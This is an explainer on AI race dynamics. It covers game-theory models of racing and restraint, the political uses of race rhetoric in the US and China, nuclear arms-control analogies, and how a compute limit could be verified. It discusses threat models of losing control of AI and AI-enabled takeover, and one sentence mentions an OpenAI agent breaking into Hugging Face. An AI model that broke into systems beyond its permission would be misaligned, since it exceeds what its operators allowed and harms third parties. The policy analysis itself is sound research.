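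### When safety research backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that safety research can increase the total risk when teams cut corners to win. In the paper's model, two states compete to use a dangerous technology. Each can wait and learn more, use a cautious version, or use the most powerful version it can build.

Suppose the powerful version of an AI system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so two rival states both use a weaker one with a 5 per cent chance. Researchers then reduce the larger risk to 15 per cent. If both states now switch to the powerful version, the risk from each use triples. This effect, called risk compensation, stops once the powerful version is safe enough that states would use it without further improvements. After that, more safety research only helps. Bitter enemies may already be using the powerful version, so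 the research is more likely to help in their case. Risk compensation is therefore a good reason to combine safety research with limits on deployment, rather than to do less research.

Close rivals are also dangerous in this model, but the danger isn't always greatest when they are level. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to win by cutting corners, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard in this second case to a runner who is far enough behind to need a shortcut but close enough for the shortcut to work.

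People seem to behave similarly. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. A government has far more to lose than these participants did, but also more reason to fear defeat.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

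People who think nobody can stop an AI race often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Another game, the stag hunt, is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Here, each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, and races only if it expects the other to race.

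*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows how one model can produce either game. Two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the careful country still comes first with probability x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger, which includes losing control of the AI.

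Let A be 12, B be 2 and x be 20 per cent. If c is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the first country's payoff given first:

| c = 1 | Second country is careful | Second country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First country is careful** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **First country accelerates** | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating gives a country 9 instead of 7 if its rival is careful, and 6 instead of 3 if its rival accelerates. Both countries accelerate and get 6, although they could have had 7. If c is 4, the game changes:

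| c = 4 | Second country is careful | Second country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First country is careful** | 7, 7 | 0, 6 |
| **First country accelerates** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now a country with a careful rival gets 7 by being careful and only 6 by accelerating, so neither has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. This is a stag hunt. The game changes where the cost equals the expected gain from accelerating alone:

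c = (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 0.3 × 10 = 3

The expected harm from acceleration can be read as the extra chance of losing control multiplied by the damage. Suppose losing control would do 100 units of damage to each country. A government that believes acceleration adds a 1 per cent chance of this is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that believes it adds 4 per cent is in a stag hunt. The threshold between the two games is 3 per cent.

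Both governments need to hold the more worried belief. If one puts c at 4 and the other puts it at 1, the second will accelerate whatever the first does, and the first will reluctantly follow. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks, which makes agreement look easier than it may be.

Shared worry is still not enough to prevent a race, because mutual racing is also stable in a stag hunt. With the numbers above, a country should be careful only if it thinks its rival has at least a 3/c chance of being careful. This threshold falls as the danger gets worse, from 75 per cent when c is 4 to 30 per cent when c is 10, so the countries need less trust in each other.

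A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar calculation for the choice between building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and not building it at all. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of doom is above 10 per cent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. How bad it would be to lose to a rival does not change these thresholds, because they concern the temptation to build when the rival has stopped, but it does affect how sure each side must be that the other has stopped.

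One reader objected that superintelligence might save a leader from dying of old age. Such a leader could value winning far more than their country does, and so would hold back only if the chance of doom were higher.

Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma because they leave out disasters that would harm both sides. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula includes no shared disaster, so a country that pauses alone can only become less secure. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

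In many prisoner's dilemmas, rivals who meet repeatedly can cooperate by threatening to retaliate later. AGI weakens this threat because the contest ends when someone builds it. Abraham and colleagues find that benefits received before then can still sustain an agreement, especially when AGI is far off. If c is 1 in the example above and each country sticks to one strategy, the payoff per round from being careful has to exceed the payoff from accelerating alone by about 0.2 when AGI is on average ten rounds away, and by 2 when it is two rounds away. Countries that want an agreement would therefore do better to make it early.

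### The self-interested case for a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that states could adopt a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In its model, two states choose once between racing and pausing. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C on the same scale.

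For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. This last outcome is impossible in the RAND model because one accelerating country imposes the full cost on both. In their model, a pausing state still has about an 18 per cent chance of beating a racing one, and so of preventing the catastrophe.

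Unequal states can end up in a worse position. A state with a lead of 0.2 will pause once C exceeds about 1.4, whatever its rival does, but the rival will keep racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while its rival races on recklessly, much like the frustrated laggard described by Stafford and colleagues.

The "pause" in this model is more attractive than a real moratorium would be, because one of the pausing states still builds superintelligence, and does so with complete safety. A real moratorium would delay the benefits, and researchers might never find a way to remove all the risk. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but readers can check the formulas themselves.

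Roussel and colleagues accept that room for a moratorium is currently limited, but they think it is growing because experts, governments and the public are more worried about losing control. This worry is weak evidence about C, which measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good a safe win would be, because people may come to see both as larger as AI becomes more capable.

### The Manhattan Trap

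*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States needs a new Manhattan Project to build superintelligence before China does. The argument assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions but argue that they make racing extremely dangerous.

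The first danger is war. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project's data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this risk if the rival did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project that large would be difficult to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it thought it could win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. Spying by the rival makes the problem worse, because it would erase the lead if it succeeded and give the rival more reason to attack if it failed.

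A decisive advantage also makes losing control more likely. To gain one, a state would need its AI to improve so quickly that no other state could catch up, which would leave researchers very little time to learn how to control it. An AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat its own country's army. Even if the project's leaders kept control of the AI, they would have enough power to overthrow their democracy.

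Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who wants a decisive advantage but ignores the danger that comes with it. However, a decisive advantage also increases the gain from coming first, which is A − B in the RAND model. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so the two assumptions alone are not enough to determine whether the danger or the gain is larger.

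Their own example shows how a state that fears superintelligence might still race to build it. The state sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the state holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Evidence that lowered its estimate for China below 10 per cent would change its decision, even if its engineers learned nothing new about safety.

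### Companies racing one another

Companies also have reason to hurry because each bears only part of the harm its speed could cause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for commercial leadership. A catastrophe would ruin all three. In the main scenario, racing companies take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared limit on research would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent.

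The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions borrowed from another scenario, so the model cannot show how likely a catastrophe is, but it is more useful for comparing remedies. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects it to leave the pace unchanged, because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

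In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more optimistic about what companies can do without a government. In their model, two companies can speed up, pause or resume at any time. If the risk of disaster is low, both race. If it is high, only holding back is stable. In between, either pattern can last, so what each company expects of the other matters.

Restraint becomes harder if companies can hide new capabilities, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep watching each other and can respond. This is more realistic for a pause that has to last for months or years, so openness about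 capabilities is probably worth its risks.

### Winning quickly or agreeing to stop

The same metaphor supports two opposite safeguards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because a country could break out of it too easily. If that is right, the safer course is for the more careful competitor to win. Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating could make relations between the powers more stable, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Katzke and Futerman start from the same rivalry but call for an agreement.

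*Racing to the Precipice* gives some support to both sides. At an enmity of 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 20 per cent. But the lead has to come from greater capability, since a team that gets ahead by skipping precautions has already given up the safety it wanted. Reducing the enmity to 0.25 would have the same effect with the lead still at 0.2.

The choice between the two safeguards depends on how the expected harm from losing control of AI compares with the expected gain from getting ahead. If the harm is smaller, each side has a reason to break an agreement to stop, and a country that trusts one may lose the race. If the harm is larger, both sides prefer to stop, provided each is confident enough that the other will. The race metaphor does not help anyone estimate this harm, because a reckless winner of an ordinary race does not usually destroy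 the other runners. Whether the United States and China are actually racing is a separate question.

Estimating c also requires deciding what "stopping" means. In the RAND model, it means developing AGI more carefully, and c includes only the danger that haste adds. If careful development were just as dangerous, c would be zero and racing would be the better choice in the model, however likely a catastrophe was. A country that believed this would need the option of not building AGI at all, which the model does not include.

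## How talk of an AI race has been used in politics

American officials and companies have used the race with China to argue for lighter regulation, more public money and tighter controls on chip exports. Some have also used it to argue for selling chips to China. According to Transformer's May 2026 history, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea took hold in Washington after 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030.

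### Fewer rules and more public money

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Supporters justified the ban by pointing to competition with China. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote the head of a technology trade group who called the ban "important in the race against China" and advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from the bill.

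Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. It begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance". The administration planned to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI rules, speed up data centre construction and buy more AI for the government, especially the armed forces.

Companies had used similar language when the government asked for their advice on the plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that in the global AI competition "policy decisions will determine the outcome", as the legal scholar Gilad Abiri documents in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Both companies wanted relief from state laws. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used competition with China to support every policy it proposed, including looser copyright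 rules for training data.

People have also cited the race when asking for government money. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a congressional commission on China made a Manhattan Project for AGI its top recommendation. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence "threadbare". No such project followed, but the Pentagon's annual request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which had both cited China in pressing for more military AI, won large defence contracts in these years. The Pentagon might have bought more AI anyway, since the technology was improving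 quickly.

### One race and two chip policies

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Key officials had come to believe that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance, and they wanted to keep China from building it first. Several people who worked on the controls had connections with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and one had studied existential risk at Oxford.

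The Trump administration still described AI as a race but changed what counted as winning. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips abroad. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that when the administration eased the export controls in 2025, security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the decision "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's edge in AI. The government later allowed Nvidia to sell its more powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Supporters of export controls also wanted America to win, but they defined winning differently. In testimony to a Senate committee, David Feith used the same race to argue for the controls.

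In November 2026 the government tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a parent company there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on.

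In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using computers in third countries. The bureau calls the United States the global leader but does not mention a race, which shows that a government can restrict a rival's access to technology without using that metaphor.

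### How often people talk about a race

Researchers at CSET searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, published between 2012 and 2019, for descriptions of AI as a competition. They counted phrases such as "battle for talent" as well as "arms race". The number of articles that described AI this way grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. Most writers used the idea to explain events, though a growing share criticised it or used it to call for change. In the United States, these calls for change came mostly from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

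A larger CSET study searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four stories about AI: a competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. By 2020 the competition story was about as common as the other three combined. General news outlets had converged on it, while specialist foreign policy outlets had become more varied. But more than 95 per cent of the articles used none of the four stories, and many were plain financial reporting.

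Both studies cover only the period before ChatGPT's release. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and finds what it calls "AI nationalism". Industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values, and several senators then did the same. This fits Stone's finding that industry speakers used the race metaphor consistently. But some senators may already have held this view, and a close reading of a few hearings cannot show how common the language has become.

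### How Chinese officials describe the competition

Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told senior officials to take the high ground in core AI technologies. Gao Wen, a prominent computer scientist, wrote in the party newspaper People's Daily in 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Officials talk more about fairness when they address foreign audiences. At the United Nations in 2023, China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony, and in 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for global solidarity on AI.

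Chinese officials mainly describe a contest to use AI throughout the economy. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through many industries and had no single winner. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the researcher Kristy Loke conclude that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. They think American companies are racing each other towards it.

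Some Chinese executives, including those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they want to build AGI. They have much less money and fewer chips than their American competitors, so they may emphasise efficiency partly because they have to. Public documents are also limited evidence, since a government with a secret programme would not describe it in a five-year plan. Abiri, who teaches in China, notes that researchers have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and changes in its rules.

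Abiri sees some of the American pattern in China's rules for generative AI. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, and Reuters judged the final rules far less strict than the draft. The regulators kept security assessments and political censorship. So China can compete hard in AI, and relax some rules to do so, without trying to reach AGI first.

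### Whether it is a race, or an arms race

The Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which had a clear finish when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no such finish. A country with better military AI would have to keep improving it indefinitely, and could win for good only by conquering or permanently disabling its rival. Going faster can also help the competitor. OpenAI revealed little about how its first reasoning model, o1, worked when it came out in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach could succeed. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model.

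Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last. The leading makers of stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have kept their leads for decades, because manufacturing experience is hard to copy. They also accept that self-improving AI might create a lasting lead, but they doubt that the improvement would be exponential. This doubt is the weakest part of their argument, because the evidence on self-improvement is unsettled. Their criticism works well against people who talk about winning a market, but less well against those who expect an intelligence explosion.

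Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, objects to the word "arms" in "AI arms race". His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race. Two rivals' military spending must grow abnormally fast, usually by more than 10 per cent a year instead of the normal 4 or 5, because each is reacting to the other. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Scharre later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the share was about 1 per cent.

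Wallace's test applies to total military spending. The Pentagon's requests for AI funding would easily pass it on their own, since they grew by about 31 per cent a year from 2021 to 2024, but spending on any new technology can grow quickly from a small base.

Scharre still considers the competition dangerous and thinks "security dilemma" describes it better. As an example of the harm hurrying can do, he cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. The Marine Corps was under pressure to keep its development on schedule, and testers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Officials who talk about a race deliberately add to this kind of pressure. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wants an "AI-first" military, has said that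 "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### Whether deregulation would make a country safer

Abiri argues that dropping safety rules to win the race would fail even if the race were real. The strategy makes sense only if safety rules slow developers enough to matter, the extra speed produces a lasting lead, and being first makes a country safer despite the dangers of hasty development.

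**A lasting lead.** Abiri cites a popular ranking in which people compare two models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on that ranking fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in 2024. The MMLU figures exaggerate the convergence, because the best models were nearing the maximum score and could not pull further ahead.

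The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. The best Chinese models still trail the best American ones by some months, and Chinese companies may be keeping up partly by copying. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. If copying explains much of China's progress, American companies cannot leave their Chinese rivals behind just by developing models faster, because each new model gives those rivals something better to copy.

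Two developments could make the lead last longer. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in November. AI could also speed up research more for the leader than for its rivals. If a company is six months ahead and doubles its speed while its rival continues at the old pace, its lead after a year will equal 18 months of progress at that pace. If the rival also doubles its speed, it can cover the original six-month gap in three months. Neither development supports the case for deregulation, because chip controls and automated research do not require a government to repeal safety rules.

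Abiri gives examples of regulation that did not slow an industry down. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that included fees from drug companies. This shows that a well-funded regulator can work faster, though review still takes time. But in one of Abiri's Chinese examples, Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it, a delay that matters a great deal when the leader is only months ahead. Later models reportedly cleared the process within weeks.

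Government orders have also delayed American companies. Anthropic lost more than two weeks to the June 2026 order against its two newest models, but it was still among the leaders in November. This was only one short interruption, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any delay would make the United States lose the race.

A short lead in AI can improve a country's security if the country uses it well. For example, the first country with an AI system that finds software flaws could repair its own computers before others get a similar system. But the first developer also has to control its system, which could cause harm without any involvement from China, as the OpenAI agent did when it broke into Hugging Face. Arbel and Tokson add that many AI companies cannot keep out skilled foreign spies, so a company that rushes ahead may also be developing the technology for its rivals.

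Abiri's argument requires only one of the three assumptions to be false, and the first looks doubtful for any lead that comes from deregulation. But he is arguing against people who think every month gained matters more than any reduction in risk. Someone could reject that view and still think a particular safety rule causes more delay than its benefits justify.

### Why a lead might still matter

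The White House expects the country with the largest AI industry to set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. At a 2025 AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance, propaganda and military power. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has said a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

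None of these reasons depends on a race having a finish line. Scharre rejects the idea of an arms race, but he gives a historical example that supports them, in which nobody won a race but being ahead mattered enormously. In 1790 China produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods and Europe about a quarter. By 1900, after Europe had industrialised, Europe's share was 62 per cent and China's was 6 per cent. Europeans turned their economic lead into military power, and by 1914 they occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land.

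Some people also want a lead for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it by spending more time on alignment when that became urgent. His argument fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a more capable leader can take more precautions. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes China would not attack before the United States finished, and that an American government would choose to spend its lead on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would.

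America may be six months ahead of China while its leading company is only a few weeks ahead of another American company. To use the national lead for safety, the government would have to slow all the leading American companies at once. That would take the kind of regulation that people often oppose by citing the race.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the risks of talking about a race as well as those of an actual one. If each country believes the other is racing, that belief alone can set off a security dilemma. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of a race with China to superintelligence a dangerous fiction, "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". There is only anecdotal evidence that the story has changed China's behaviour. When the White House released its Action Plan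 in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference said the plan's opening line made it harder for people in China to argue for safety measures.

History offers better evidence that mistaken beliefs about a rival can lead a country to build weapons.

| | What Americans feared | What was true | What the United States built |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1939–1945 | Germany would build one first | Germany had given up on a large-scale effort in 1942 | The first atomic bombs |
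| Bomber gap, mid-1950s | The Soviet Union would soon have many hundreds of long-range bombers | It had fewer than 200 by 1960 | 744 B-52 bombers by 1962 |
| Missile gap, 1957–1961 | The Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s | American intelligence estimated 10 to 25 launchers in September 1961 | 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967 |

The Soviet Union encouraged some of these mistakes. At a 1955 air show it apparently flew the same bombers past foreign observers more than once, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missiles. Some Americans also had reasons to believe the worst. The US Air Force, which would operate the new missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

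The American missile build-up continued after Kennedy's defence secretary told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. At that point the Air Force had not deployed a single Minuteman. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The American missiles were one of its reasons for building them, along with others such as its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis. The atomic bomb spread in a similar way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that the Soviet Union could not have built its bomb so quickly without stealing secrets from the American project.

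The missile gap is an imperfect comparison for AI. Americans wrongly thought they were behind in missiles, whereas most measures of AI put the United States ahead, including those reviewed in CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*. Outsiders can also test the models that Chinese companies release, which they could not do with Soviet missiles. The intentions of China's leaders are more uncertain and can't be observed directly, but a national project to build AGI would probably have to bring together much of China's scarce computing power. As of May 2026, Transformer reported no concerted move by the Chinese government to do that.

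## Arms control, treaties and verification

American analysts dropped the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead, from their estimates in 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet launch sites. In 1972 the two countries signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles, and each used its own satellites to check that the other complied. People who describe AI as a weapon often hope to verify agreements in a similar way, with inspectors counting AI chips instead of missile launchers. But nuclear diplomats and strategists tried several quite different arrangements, and each now has an AI version.

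### Four arrangements from the nuclear age

The most ambitious approach to nuclear arms control was international ownership. The Baruch Plan, which the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. No country could have vetoed punishments for violations. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have given them up once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. According to Hatz, one group concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Rivals would probably object to an AI agreement that made one country's dominance permanent. Even so, Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) have revived the idea of international control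 for emerging technologies such as AI.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 accepted that five countries had nuclear weapons and aimed to stop others from getting them. The other members promised not to build any and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, copies the bargain as well as the inspections. Countries that regulate advanced AI would share its benefits and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Most countries have kept their NPT promise not to build nuclear weapons, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea left, and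 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

Rivals who already have a weapon can also agree to limit it. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers on each side. It did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count, so both countries put more warheads on each missile and had thousands more by the end of the decade. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of missiles, and inspectors watched the two sides destroy almost 2,700 of them. The United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The AI version of these treaties is a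 limit on the compute anyone may use to train a model, as in the draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Deterrence works without any agreement. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, which strategists called mutual assured destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adapts this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres. No country would try, because each would expect this response.

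Mutual assured destruction and mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) have similar names but rely on different threats. Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, which would be hard to miss. Under MAIM, it would have to act before a rival achieved dominance through AI, so it would need to recognise the attempt in time and distinguish it from an ordinary commercial project. That would require much of the information that treaty inspectors collect, but the country would have to get it without inspectors. Baum and colleagues (2022), also included in Hatz's review, use deterrence for the opposite purpose, suggesting that threats of retaliation could protect AI infrastructure from attack. A country that protected its data centres this way would have little reason to fear MAIM.

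### What 43 studies use the comparison for

Hatz searched academic databases and the web and selected 43 articles and reports that draw explicitly on nuclear history to give advice about AI. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, and others study security strategy, international agreements or domestic safety rules. The studies of domestic rules are the most optimistic. For example, they suggest that AI developers, like nuclear operators, should have to show that certain risks are below a fixed threshold before they proceed. The studies that discuss an "IAEA for AI" mostly stress its limitations, including the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement.

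Critics of the nuclear comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon while AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, and that people disagree about AI's risks. Hatz accepts these points but argues that the comparison can help even where the two fields differ. It gives researchers precise concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing how AI is different. It also helps them avoid approaches that failed, such as the Baruch Plan. Finally, it makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once made similar ones. The physicist Niels Bohr, for example, proposed international control of atomic energy to both Churchill and Roosevelt.

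Hatz's review is a good defence of the nuclear comparison as a research tool, but it offers less evidence about the comparison's effect on policy. It covers only works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so it cannot show how often the comparison misleads less careful people. Nuclear history can also make very different radical proposals respectable, including both international control and a new Manhattan Project.

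### How inspectors would check a compute limit

Inspectors cannot photograph a model from space, but they can look for the chips that train it. Suppose two countries agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Checking this would take four steps:

1. **Count the chips.** Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, and their records show how many they have made and sold. Inspectors would also have to trace chips that people bought before the agreement or smuggled afterwards.
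2. **Locate them.** Owners declare where their chips are, and inspectors check the serial numbers on site. Chips could also answer coded messages from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away.
3. **Estimate the size of a training run.** Inspectors multiply the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice (utilisation) and by the running time.
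4. **Inspect what the chips did.** The owner may say that they were answering customers' questions and not training anything, so inspectors need a way to check.

For the third step, take a data centre with 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. If they run for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

An inspector who does not trust the owner's figure for utilisation can assume 100 per cent, which gives 7.8 × 10^25. Even then, this data centre could not break the limit in 90 days. It could do so in about 290 days at 40 per cent utilisation, or 116 days at 100 per cent, so inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody continued an old training run after they left. They would also need to know about the owner's other sites, since a developer could divide one run among several data centres.

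Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a method for the fourth step. Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check whether the stored fingerprints match the record. A fingerprint does not reveal the weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

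Random checks are good at detecting large violations. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them to train a banned model. If inspectors check 50 chips at random, they have only about a 1 in 200 chance of picking none of those 10,000.

### Why the limit would have to keep falling

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and another that it falls tenfold. The table applies both rates to the data centre above, assuming the same chips, utilisation and 90 days.

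| Years later | Chips needed if compute falls threefold a year | Operations needed at that rate | Chips needed if compute falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 10,000 |
| 1 | About 3,300 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1,000 |
| 2 | About 1,100 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 100 |
| 3 | About 370 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 10 |

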